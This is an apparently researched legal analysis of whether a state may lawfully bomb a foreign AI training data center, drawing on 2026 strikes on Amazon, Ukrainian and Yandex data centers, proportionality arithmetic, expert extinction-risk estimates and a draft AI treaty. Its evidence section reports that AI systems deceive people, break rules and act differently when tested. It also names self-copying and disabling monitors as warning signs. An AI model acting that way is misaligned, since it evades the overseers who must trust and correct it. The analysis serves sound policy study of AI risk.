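On March 1, 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterward, possibly by a drone aimed at something nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centers in a military operation.

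Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers started fires and cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, people in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the sites there were still not working normally eleven days later. The article mentions no deaths or injuries at the sites.

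Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* cites a September 15 notice in which Amazon reported that it had permanently lost the customer data in one of its Emirati zones (separately run groups of data centers) and in all of its Bahraini ones. After six months, it was still trying to recover data in two other Emirati zones. Most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Another Iranian drone reportedly hit an Amazon site in Bahrain on April 1, so the losses there may not all date from the first attack.

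Iranian state television said the aim was to identify how these centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. There is no public evidence that any armed force was using them.

Accounts of the attacks on Tehran are much less detailed. Moffet and Travers write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers there on March 5, in response to Iran's attacks. Georgia Tech, citing *The Jerusalem Post*, adds that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a data center of the state-run Bank Sepah on March 11. Neither account gives the casualties, the services lost, the repair time or the attackers' justification.

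### Ukraine and Russia

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers in September 2026. After drones hit Kyiv on September 23, about 100,000 households in and around the city had trouble getting online (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*). One provider restored service to most of its customers in about two hours, while another temporarily lost nearly half its network. Two people died in Kyiv that day and at least 43 were injured, but the drones also hit homes, a railway and a market, so it is unclear how many of these casualties the data center strikes caused.

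The attacks continued on October 19, when a ballistic missile damaged a data center belonging to the telecom company Datagroup so badly that the company will not reopen it. None of its employees was hurt, and Datagroup kept serving clients from backup sites, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

Russia's Defense Ministry said the data centers handled intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that the ministry also posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox". Ukraine's foreign minister replied that the sites were civilian and that people needed the internet for warnings of incoming missiles.

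Ukraine struck back with drones at data centers belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google, in Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and the Vladimir region on October 11. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites shut down completely, and Kaluga lost several modules. President Volodymyr Zelensky called the strikes a response in kind (Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026)). Nobody was hurt at Sasovo, and press accounts of the other two strikes mention no casualties.

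After the attack described in Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026), Russians could not order taxis, make payments or read their email. The article also lists problems at news sites, St. Petersburg's airport and a service that monitors blood sugar for people with diabetes. One user complained that their money was frozen and they had none for food. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan lost taxi and food-delivery services, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems.

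Meduza expected a full recovery to take months. By November 10, Yandex had restored access to about 97 percent of the affected cloud customers' data and had stopped trying to recover the remaining 3 percent, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Yandex attributed the loss to equipment damage and to customers not keeping outside backups. Customers who had turned on automatic backups lost nothing.

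### From cloud sites to training clusters

The Yandex sites are the closest match to State B's data center, because they housed three supercomputers that the company used partly to train AI. Their condition was still unclear on October 12. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have little effect on the global AI race but to set back Russian AI, because the machines ran on American chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

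The strikes destroyed data only for customers who had not backed it up elsewhere. A developer whose model weights are worth billions would surely have backups. State A could therefore destroy the records of small businesses that had nothing to do with the dangerous training run, while the project kept its weights.

Yandex's experience also suggests that harm to the public can grow faster than the number of buildings hit, so State A could not estimate the harm from bombing ten sites by multiplying the harm from bombing one. Yandex used to practice shutting down one data center and moving its work to the others. It did this after the first strike, when its network connectivity fell to about 70 percent of normal, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk 2026). After the third strike, its cloud platform went into emergency mode because it had run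 out of spare capacity.

A cluster used only to train AI would have few outside customers, so destroying it should disrupt daily life much less than destroying a commercial data center. But a company may also run its finished models at the same site, in which case a strike could disrupt every business that relies on them. A strike on a remote, highly automated site might kill few people directly, but several of the Kyiv data centers were in office buildings, where a strike also endangers people working on other floors.

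### When a data center is a military objective

State A and State B are at peace, but State A's first missile would start an international armed conflict, and *jus in bello* would bind both sides equally from that moment.

An attacker may aim only at military objectives. As Michael Schmitt explains in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026), an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Anything else is a civilian object. The attacker must apply the test to each target separately and cannot treat a whole company, network or industry as a military objective.

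A data center meets the first condition if it stores military intelligence or runs military AI. The particular building has to serve the armed forces, so a contract between them and its owner is not enough. Amazon, for example, sells cloud services to the Pentagon, but the United States generally requires its contractors to keep government data on American soil or American military bases.

Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes finds too little public information to reach a firm verdict, while Moffet and Travers consider the strikes likely war crimes. Just Security's caution seems right, since governments rarely disclose where they store military data. But Iran's stated reason weakens its case, because an attacker has to establish a target's military role before striking and, on the prevailing view, must treat the target as civilian if in doubt.

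*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the Russian and Ukrainian justifications. Russia claimed military use, which would matter if true, but outsiders have not been able to verify the claim. Ukraine spoke of responding in kind. Both countries are parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Russia's conduct could not by itself make Yandex's buildings lawful targets. Each building had to be a military objective in its own right.

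Zelensky also said that social media had fewer hostile bots after the strikes. Allnutt (2026) reports in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* that many researchers dispute this, because most of the lost traffic came from programs that index websites for Yandex's search engine. Even a real drop in propaganda would be a political or psychological gain, which Schmitt does not count as a military advantage.

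Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. The dominant view treats the whole building as a military objective, but Schmitt would treat the rest as civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and hit only that. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* divides a data center into its buildings, servers and data, and assesses each separately. These distinctions matter more in a cyberattack than in an airstrike, since a missile cannot hit only one customer's servers. For that reason, Moffet and Travers think bombing a shared site may be indiscriminate even if an army is using it.

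### A training cluster with no military user

Suppose State B's data center is used only to train one commercial AI system. No military uses the center, and the only danger it poses is from what the training run may produce.

In a case of hostile use, State A can reasonably argue that the data center is a military objective. An arms factory is a military objective before its weapons reach the front, and a data center that trains AI for an army is similar. If State B's armed forces have ordered the system, the data center is already in military use. If they only plan to adopt it later, State A has to rely on the data center's "purpose", meaning its intended future use.

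Under the purpose test, Schmitt requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the military use will happen. Speculation, worst-case assumptions and the mere possibility of conversion are not enough. For example, he considers a warehouse full of ordinary electronic parts civilian when the parts could go into drones but no army has bought or otherwise claimed them. A general-purpose AI that State B's army could license, but has shown no sign of wanting, is much like those parts.

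State A could also have only a limited time in which to bomb a data center legally. Having trained a military AI in the past does not make a data center a legal target, so the building may become civilian again once the finished system is running elsewhere. Bombing it would stop being useful at about the same time.

The risk of losing control of an AI does not fit the definition of a military objective well. An AI that escaped its makers and killed people would contribute nothing to State B's military action, and it would kill State B's soldiers too. The cluster does not meet the purpose test either, because nobody intends it for that use. On a plain reading, the cluster is a civilian object and State A may not attack it, even if the strike meets every requirement of self-defense.

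The law can recognize a state's right of self-defense and still forbid it to attack the only target that matters. For example, a state under invasion may not massacre the invader's civilians, even if nothing else would end the war.

State A might answer that the AI itself is the enemy. If an escaped AI could commit an armed attack, as assumed here, then the cluster is where the attacker is being built, and it contributes to the AI's military action. This would make the two bodies of law consistent. However, *jus in bello* was written for wars between states and organized armed groups, and an unfinished program is neither. State A would also need reliable evidence that this run would produce an attacker, and a forecast of catastrophe may be hard to distinguish from a worst-case assumption.

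The United States defines military objectives more broadly, to include whatever sustains an enemy's capacity to fight, such as oil exports that pay for a war. State A could make the same argument about a highly profitable AI industry. Most states and commentators reject this view because nearly every business supports a war effort in some way. The argument would also justify bombing the cluster for the money it earns, which has nothing to do with why State A fears it, and an enemy could use it to justify attacking State A's own data centers.

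Many lawyers think that briefly interrupting computers, without damaging or disabling them, is not an "attack" in the legal sense. If they are right, State A might lawfully stop the run by hacking even though it could not lawfully bomb the building.

Under present law, a cluster training a system for State B's armed forces can be a lawful target if the evidence is good, but a purely commercial cluster whose only danger is loss of control probably cannot be. A government planning to strike a commercial cluster of this kind should expect its own military lawyers to raise the problem.

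### Proportionality and precautions in attack

If the cluster qualifies, State A must also satisfy the *jus in bello* rule of proportionality, which compares the civilian harm expected from each attack with its military advantage. Both are narrower than in the proportionality test for self-defense.

Proportionality in attack counts fewer kinds of harm than proportionality in self-defense, which includes economic harm. Just Security explains that inconvenience alone does not count under the attack rule, so the lost access to bank accounts in Dubai would matter only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether loss of a system's functions counts, or whether data is an "object" that an attacker can damage. If a strike hurt nobody but wiped out the records of 10,000 businesses, that loss might carry little weight under the attack rule, though it would count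 under the self-defense rule.

The benefit must also be military, so State A would have to explain how the strike would affect State B's military operations. If State B's army is waiting to use the AI system, the advantage is clear. Preventing a loss of control over the system would protect everyone, but it is a military advantage only if the AI itself counts as the enemy.

Attackers must count reasonably foreseeable harm beyond the building when they assess proportionality. Cutting off a hospital's records or a region's water controls could kill people many miles away. Such effects are hard to predict because outsiders seldom know what a particular data center hosts, but that ignorance would not excuse State A if it had made no effort to find out.

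State A must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. It would have to verify that the target is the right building, consider other weapons and tactics, and choose an hour when few people are inside. If it could achieve the same military result through a cyber operation or by hitting one hall instead of the whole site, it would generally have to do so. Additional Protocol I also requires an effective warning before an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. A twenty-minute warning might let the staff escape without giving them time to copy the weights, though it would not save the customers' data.

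State B must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, for example by keeping military systems out of buildings that hold medical or banking data. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, note that such peacetime decisions may determine the risks civilians face once fighting starts. South Korea, for example, has a separate data center for its defense ministry. But if State B housed military and civilian systems together, State A would still owe the civilians the same precautions.

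### Which losses count in self-defense

No court has specified which of a data center's users count in the *jus ad bellum* balance of harms. The case for counting hospital patients is the simplest, because their deaths and injuries would be physical consequences of the strike, even if they were far away. The attacking state might not know which hospitals use the data center, but it should assume that some use a large public cloud site unless it has evidence otherwise.

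Harm to ordinary cloud customers also counts in the proportionality assessment, because Principle 5 of the Chatham House principles covers economic consequences. Losing a taxi app for an afternoon should count for almost nothing, but a company that permanently loses its accounts has suffered a real loss. That loss counts even if the company should have kept a backup. The missing backup may be a good reason for Yandex to refuse compensation, but proportionality concerns the likely effects of the force, and State A can foresee that some customers will have no backup.

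**Users in third states** have a strong claim to be counted in the proportionality assessment, because they did not build the dangerous system and could not have stopped it. Consistency also favors including them, because if State A justifies the strike by the lives it would save everywhere, it must also count the harm it would do everywhere.

A data center may hold a third state's government data. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg. If a strike destroyed such records, the state that owned them could object that it had attacked nobody. The International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles on state responsibility leaves open how far self-defense against one state excuses harm to another, so the attacking state might owe compensation even for a lawful strike.

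None of these losses would outweigh human extinction, but they could matter a lot if State A feared only a loss of influence or territory. They also matter to lawyers like Schmitt who reject the balance of harms but require the least harmful feasible method. The number of customers in the building is a good reason to cut power to one hall instead of burning down the site.

State A should also consider the losses that retaliation could cause. Ukraine hit Yandex after Russia hit Kyiv's data centers, and Moffet and Travers describe the bombing in Tehran as a response to the drone attacks in the Gulf. In October 2026, Iran's security chief warned that Gulf data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed. If the risk of escalation counts against a conventional strike, State A would have to consider the people who depend on its own and its allies' data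 centers.

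## Weighing an uncertain catastrophe

The balance of harms compares the damage from defensive force with "the harm expected from the attack". Suppose State A's experts put the chance that the training run ends in human extinction at 10 percent. The expected harm could then mean eight billion deaths, the toll if the catastrophe happens, or 800 million, that toll multiplied by its probability. The gap between the two readings widens as the probability falls.

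### Two readings of "expected"

Wilmshurst repeats the phrase in her commentary without explaining it. Respondents to the questionnaire leaned toward counting the attack's full toll. Vaughan Lowe compared the damage from the force with the harm that might reasonably follow from the "successful completion" of the attack, which assumes that the attack happens and succeeds. Daniel Bethlehem looked to the scale of the threatened attack. Malcolm Shaw wanted a realistic analysis of the threat but did not suggest that a less likely attack should count for less.

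Lawyers consider probability when they decide whether a state may use force at all. Colin Warbrick thought even a lenient rule would require "a concrete prospect, not a speculative possibility". *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* reserves the term "pre-emptive self-defence" for cases where a state has good reasons to believe an attack is likely and near at hand. Bethlehem's 2012 list of factors, which JUSTICE quotes, includes the probability of an attack and its likely scale, but gives no method for combining them.

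Probability therefore works mainly as an entry condition. If that condition is strict, discounting harm by its probability hardly matters, since it would reduce the expected harm of a 95 percent likely invasion by only 5 percent. A 10 percent danger would normally fail the condition. State A meets it only if we assume, for argument's sake, that the threat is imminent.

John Yoo, who worked in the US Justice Department after the attacks of September 11, 2001, has proposed a test closer to multiplying harm by probability. *Using Force* argues for replacing the usual test of imminence with a flexible standard that depends less on timing and more on the size of the potential harm and the probability of an attack. Yoo presented this as a challenge to the academic consensus. The debate continues, and he was a listed speaker at the Federalist Society's *2026 Mike Lewis Memorial Forum*, on whether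 a lower threshold for force would make the world safer. The program also includes the standard objection that a looser rule invites states to use self-defense as a pretext for aggression.

The best legal argument for discounting harms by their probability comes from the nuclear weapons opinion, in which the International Court of Justice told states to consider the risk of escalation, an uncertain harm, when they judge proportionality. A state should apply the same rule to the harm its strike might cause and the harm it is trying to prevent. If State A counts a nuclear war at 1 percent of its death toll because the war is unlikely, it should not count extinction in full. Discounting neither would be absurd, because a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would then outweigh a near-certain war that killed a billion people. Discounting both seems the better reading, though no court has adopted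 it.

### The break-even point

Suppose the strike would kill 500 people and carries a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million. These figures are illustrative, as are the others in this example. The expected loss is:

500 + (0.01 × 100,000,000) = 1,000,500 lives

The threat is to 8 billion people, so the strike breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1,000,500 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or about 0.0125 percentage points (one chance in 8,000).

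To estimate how many lives a strike would save, State A should multiply 8 billion by the amount the strike lowers the probability of catastrophe. A run with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone represents 800 million expected deaths, but a strike prevents all of them only if it eliminates the danger. The delaying strike in the earlier illustration has a 24 percent chance of averting the catastrophe, so it would lower the probability from 10 percent to 7.6 percent and save an expected 192 million lives.

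Even that assumes nobody else is building a similar system. If a company in another country would finish an equally risky one three months later, destroying State B's cluster would barely change the probability that people die. The strike could also raise that probability, because other developers might hurry, hide their work and skip safety tests for fear of being bombed next. If the total probability rose from 10 percent to 10.5 percent, the strike would add an expected 40 million deaths to the 1,000,500. If a strike speeds up rival projects enough to cancel the reduction in risk, it has no benefit to weigh, however dangerous the bombed project was. Philippe Sands, another Chatham House participant, quoted the legal scholar Thomas Franck's warning that anticipatory self-defense can "cause the very calamity it anticipates".

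The break-even point depends much more on the chance and size of a nuclear war than on the number of people killed in the building. Each row below assumes 500 direct deaths and a threat to 8 billion people.

| Chance of nuclear war | Deaths in that war | Expected loss from the strike | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 500 | 0.000006 |
| 1 percent | 100 million | 1,000,500 | 0.0125 |
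| 10 percent | 100 million | 10,000,500 | 0.125 |
| 10 percent | 1 billion | 100,000,500 | 1.25 |
| 30 percent | 5 billion | 1,500,000,500 | 18.75 |

On the assumptions in the last row, even a strike that completely removed a 10 percent risk of extinction would be disproportionate.

The result is very different for hostile use. Suppose State B is certain to use the finished system to conquer State A, killing a million people, and the strike is certain to prevent it. If the strike has a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 100 million, it saves a million lives but causes an expected 1,000,500 deaths. State A's independence also has value, but that value alone would have to justify the strike.

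### Objections to the arithmetic

No expert can tell a 10 percent risk of extinction from a 9.98 percent risk, yet in the first example a difference that small would justify the bombing. With 8 billion lives at stake, almost any reduction in the risk outweighs the harm of a conventional strike. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after an imagined mugger who talks Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising an enormous reward that he will almost certainly never deliver. A government that wants to strike could justify it by adjusting probabilities that nobody can check.

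The law of war has an old version of this complaint. In his questionnaire answer, Nicholas Wheeler recalls the War of the Spanish Succession, which France's enemies fought for fear that Louis XIV would come to dominate Europe. The philosopher Michael Walzer objected that such reasoning lets fear alone justify war, whatever other states do. Quantifying the fear does not answer Walzer's objection, because State B has still done nothing to State A.

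The arithmetic could also justify two rivals in striking each other. Suppose both states have advanced projects and each trusts its own engineers. State A puts the risk from State B's run at 10 percent and the risk from its own at 1 percent, while State B believes the reverse. Each does the same calculation and finds that it may strike. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes a prediction that a state falling behind in the race for superintelligence "will likely feel justified" in attacking. The law of self-defense normally prevents both sides from being justified, because a state has no right to defend itself against lawful self-defense. Each government's estimate of the chance of nuclear war would also leave out the other's strike.

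These are serious objections, but leaving probability out would be worse. According to Just Security, the George W. Bush administration read self-defense as allowing force even where the probability of a future attack was "relatively low". At least in theory, that reading would have justified invading Iraq, although there was little evidence that Iraq would attack American soil or forces. Requiring near certainty before acting also ignores probability, and would force State A to tolerate a 40 percent chance of extinction. Discounting at least obliges a government to state how likely it thinks the harm is, so that others can dispute the figure.

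It is safer to use the calculation to rule out strikes than to authorize them. A strike that fails on State A's own figures is disproportionate. If it passes, State A still has to prove necessity, and should show that the result holds under less favorable assumptions, such as half the reduction and ten times the nuclear risk. When the answer depends on hundredths of a percentage point, State A does not know whether the strike would do more good than harm. State A should also apply the same estimates to its own projects. A state that called a 10 percent risk intolerable abroad but accepted it at home would struggle to defend its figures, though two sincere governments could still reach opposite conclusions.

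### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Published probability estimates range from nearly zero to nearly one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers answered a 2023 survey question about how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. The paper also reports that audience members at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question before the event. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the question was worded differently, so the figure is poor evidence of expert opinion. But AI had also advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

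Wording matters even within one group of experts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4 percent from a 2023 survey for extinction within 100 years. It also lists individual estimates, taken from secondary sources:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning: 10 to 20 percent;
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic: 10 to 25 percent;
- Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning: 20 percent;
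- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher: 46 percent;
- Dan Hendrycks: more than 80 percent;
- Eliezer Yudkowsky: more than 95 percent;
- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist: 99.9 percent.

Some of these people were estimating the risk of extinction, and others the risk of a wider class of disasters. Hendrycks and Yudkowsky, who have both written in favor of being ready to attack data centers, are near the top of the list. They may still be right, but a court would want to hear from others.

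Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that governments strictly control industries such as nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. This is a strong argument for regulation and treaties but a weaker one for bombing, because a safety rule for reactors does not risk nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded more cautiously in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power against human wishes poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

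The surveys show that the general danger is not fanciful, but their figures cover the whole future of AI, and State A needs to know the risk from the one cluster it wants to destroy. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over 1,000 large training runs, each would carry about 0.01 percentage points, which is below the break-even point in the first example. The real risk would not be spread evenly, and a run about to produce a superintelligence would carry far more than its share. But State A would need evidence that the cluster was being used for such a run.

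### Nuclear escalation between the United States and China

A 1 percent chance of nuclear war might be a reasonable estimate for a strike on a small host state with a nuclear-armed ally, but it looks low for a strike between the United States and China. Delaney estimates that the United States would back down in 60 percent of cases after a Chinese attack on American AI. If one in four of the other 40 percent ended in nuclear war, the chance of nuclear war would be 10 percent. If that war killed a billion people, the strike would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 1.25 percentage points.

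Most of the literature gives reasons for worry or calm but no numbers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war rather than let its rival gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

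Part of the danger comes from AI's possible effects on nuclear deterrence. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defense reliable, leaving a country unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to frustrate such efforts. Rendall and colleagues reply that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis. They add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might go to war believing they would win. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, also includes a debate among experts over whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities.

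Restraint has risks too. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a race to AGI and a deterrence regime based on sabotage would each raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but does not determine which would raise it more. State A should therefore count against the strike only the risk it adds. If an unchecked race carried a 3 percent chance of nuclear war and a strike raised that to 5 percent, State A would count only the extra 2 percentage points.

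*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes limiting escalation by communicating clearly and putting AI data centers far from cities. In the first example, distance from cities could save at most the 500 people killed directly, while clear communication might reduce the other million expected deaths. State A's diplomats could therefore do more than its targeting staff to make a strike proportionate.

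Hendrycks and colleagues also recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 without using one in war. The fear may still have been reasonable, since a real danger may never happen. But an official who multiplied a nuclear war's death toll by a high estimated probability of Chinese aggression could have made a case for an attack that turned out to be unnecessary.

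### Good faith and the burden of proof

Principle 4 of the Chatham House principles contains most of their requirements for evidence. It concerns imminence, but State A would use the same forecast to argue that its force was proportionate. A state may act only on a proper factual basis and after assessing the facts in good faith. The state makes the first decision, on grounds that others can assess objectively. Wilmshurst wants the evidence made public as far as is reasonable. She accepts that a government may be unable to release some of it, for instance because doing so would expose a source or because the evidence is a judgment drawn from many small pieces of information.

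Sir Franklin Berman wrote that force does not become lawful just because a state "very sincerely believes" it is necessary, since a rule allowing this would not protect a peaceable country from a lawless neighbor. He would still allow a government a reasonable margin of judgment. The other participants described the standard of proof in different ways. Christopher Greenwood asked for reasonable suspicion, with enough real evidence to convince "a detached bystander and not just someone who wants to be convinced". Bethlehem wanted a high threshold. Shaw asked what was reasonable given what a state knew, or should have known, at the time, and doubted that proof beyond reasonable doubt was realistic.

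Greenwood's bystander is the most useful of these for State A's case. A suitable bystander would understand AI and have no stake in either country's industry. Such a person might accept State A's account of the data center but reject its forecast.

The commentary also states that the more far-reaching and irreversible a state's actions are, the more it should accept the burden of showing that the facts justified them. State A could answer that extinction is irreversible too, and that the run continues while it gathers more proof. This is partly right, since Principle 4 allows a state to consider the gravity of the attack and the catastrophic results of an error. But a needless strike that started a nuclear war would also be a catastrophic error. It is sensible to ask for more proof when a measure is harder to undo. If State A turned out to be wrong, State B could resume a run that had been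 interrupted for a week, but nobody could undo the deaths of technicians killed in a strike.

Berman also raised the "fatal flaw" objection, that nobody can judge preventive force afterward, and concluded that such a doctrine is self-justifying. Probability makes judgment harder still, because a 10 percent estimate could have been right even if the run finished and nothing happened. A court could still examine whether the evidence supported the estimate when State A acted on it. State A could help by preserving test results, intercepted messages and the opinions of experts who disagreed, all dated before the attack.

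### Iraq's missing weapons

Before invading Iraq in March 2003, American and British leaders said that it had weapons of mass destruction, but investigators found no stockpiles. The US Justice Department's *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law* (2002) had concluded that anticipatory self-defense could justify the war if Security Council authorization did not. Britain did not argue self-defense, and Sands thought it was right not to. The war is therefore a weak legal precedent, but a very good example of how a threat assessment can fail.

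The 2002 US National Security Strategy shows how high stakes can take the place of evidence. It stated that a greater threat makes inaction riskier and strengthens the case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack. The same argument could be made for striking an AI project. Hans Blix, who had led the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, later called "a growing threat" too lax a criterion for using force.

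Sands argued that because most intelligence has to stay secret, the public can judge a decision for war only by its confidence in the people and methods behind it, and that the presentation of the Iraq evidence had damaged that confidence. Shaw thought the affair might have raised the standard of evidence in practice. For State A, better procedure would mean having a separate team argue that the run is safe and report its conclusions to the people who decide.

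Iraq also shows the problem with making an accused state prove its innocence, since a government cannot hand over weapons it does not have. James Gow, another participant, expected a growing burden on those accused of being a threat to show that they were not. State B would be in a worse position than Iraq, because nobody knows how to prove that an unfinished AI system is safe. No frontier project could meet this burden, including State A's.

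Inspectors could check the claims about Iraq, and were working there until shortly before the invasion. The comparison is limited because State A could be right about all the hardware in the data center and still be wrong about what the finished system would do.

### Honest mistakes

On July 3, 1988, the crew of an American warship in the Persian Gulf, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible if it made a factual mistake about an armed attack. Several other states, including Britain, France, Germany and Brazil, seemed to agree.

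The law on mistaken self-defense is unsettled, and few scholars have studied it. Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", which could mean that a state acts unlawfully whenever there was no attack, however careful it had been. Marko Milanovic, who has examined the question at length, tentatively favors a narrow exception for honest and objectively reasonable mistakes in on-the-spot reactions to an instant and overwhelming danger. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, is more permissive. Its test is whether the state reasonably concluded, from the information available at the time, that an attack was coming.

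Milanovic's exception would probably not help State A, which has weeks to study the evidence and choose when to strike. The *Tallinn Manual* standard might, but State A would then also be accountable for any tests it failed to obtain and any doubts it ignored.

A mistake might instead excuse the strike without making it lawful. Jure Vidmar treats self-defense as a justification, which means that the force is not wrongful, and asks whether international law also has room for excuses. One difficulty is that no court has compulsory jurisdiction to consider excuses case by case. An excuse would otherwise suit a needless strike, because State B could still call the attack illegal and claim compensation while other governments treated State A leniently. Without a court, that leniency might depend more on alliances than on the quality of the evidence.

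These theories assume that a state believed something false, but State A may have made no mistake. If the true chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and State A estimates it correctly, nine out of ten such strikes will destroy a system that would have harmed nobody. A rule about honest mistakes does not determine whether that is acceptable. Governments would have to decide how probable a catastrophe must be before a state may kill people to prevent it, and they have never agreed on a figure.

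### Evidence about an AI project

The project's existence is the easiest thing to prove. Scher and colleagues list ways to locate AI chips, including tracking supply chains, monitoring power consumption, collecting open-source and secret intelligence, inspecting suspicious sites and protecting whistleblowers. Together, these methods could show a detached bystander where a large training run is taking place and roughly how much computing power it has. They would not show that the result will be dangerous. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

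Tests of the system itself would be better evidence. State A would want results from a partly trained version or an earlier model the company built the same way, and independent experts should be able to repeat them. Evidence that an AI had copied itself to outside computers or disabled its monitors would be far more persuasive than a high score on a mathematics exam. Rendall and colleagues report that existing systems already sometimes deceive people and knowingly break rules, so one such incident would not distinguish State B's project from others. They also describe current methods of assessing AI as imprecise and often off target. Systems can frequently detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently, so a reassuring test would not prove State A wrong.

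The company's own records could fill part of this gap. Suppose its safety staff had written that they could not control the partly trained system, and its managers had ordered them to continue anyway. Those records would be evidence from people who knew the system and had reason to want it to succeed. A whistleblower could supply them, though State A would have to check that they were genuine and complete.

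Hostile use requires a more familiar kind of proof. Sir Adam Roberts thought an imminent attack had to involve intent, capacity, plans and active preparations. Military orders, attack plans and a contract to deliver the finished system to the armed forces would help establish these. The bystander would still need evidence that the system could do what the planners assumed.

State A also needs evidence about the effects of its own strike, which governments may neglect because they are focused on the enemy. It would have to know where the backups are, how soon another developer could produce the same system, and how State B's armed forces are likely to respond. Without that information, it cannot estimate how much the strike would reduce the risk or how much harm it would lead to, even if it has proved that the project is dangerous.

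A strong case would combine repeated tests of this system, internal warnings from its makers, State B's refusal to let anyone inspect it, and good reason to think the strike would lower the total risk. A general expert estimate of 5 or 10 percent would not meet Greenwood's standard, because it applies equally to projects that State A does not intend to strike.

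## A draft AI treaty clause on protective force

No treaty in force governs attacks on AI projects, but Scher and colleagues published a draft of one in November 2025. Under Article XII of the draft, a party could bomb a data center to stop someone from building superintelligence. The article's main conditions come from the law of self-defense. Force must be "necessary and proportionate", and a state should use it only as a last resort.

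The agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, supervise those above 10²², and move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into monitored sites. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the ban allows. A technical body would do the monitoring under an Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

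### Changes since September 2025

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its authors described themselves as "not well-versed in international law". Article XII hardly changed between the two versions, except that the November draft drops "shall", so that parties "minimize" collateral harm instead of "shall minimize" it. A court could treat both wordings as binding, though "shall" is the usual way to express a duty.

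The institutions around the article changed much more.

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones | The United States and China, at first |
| Most Council decisions | By majority, with no veto | By consensus, so either member can block them |
| Short-notice inspections | A majority of the Council must approve | Every Council member must approve |
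| Review of protective force | By the Council, which reports to a conference of all parties | By the Council alone |
| Amendments | No party may object | Only the Council's members must agree |
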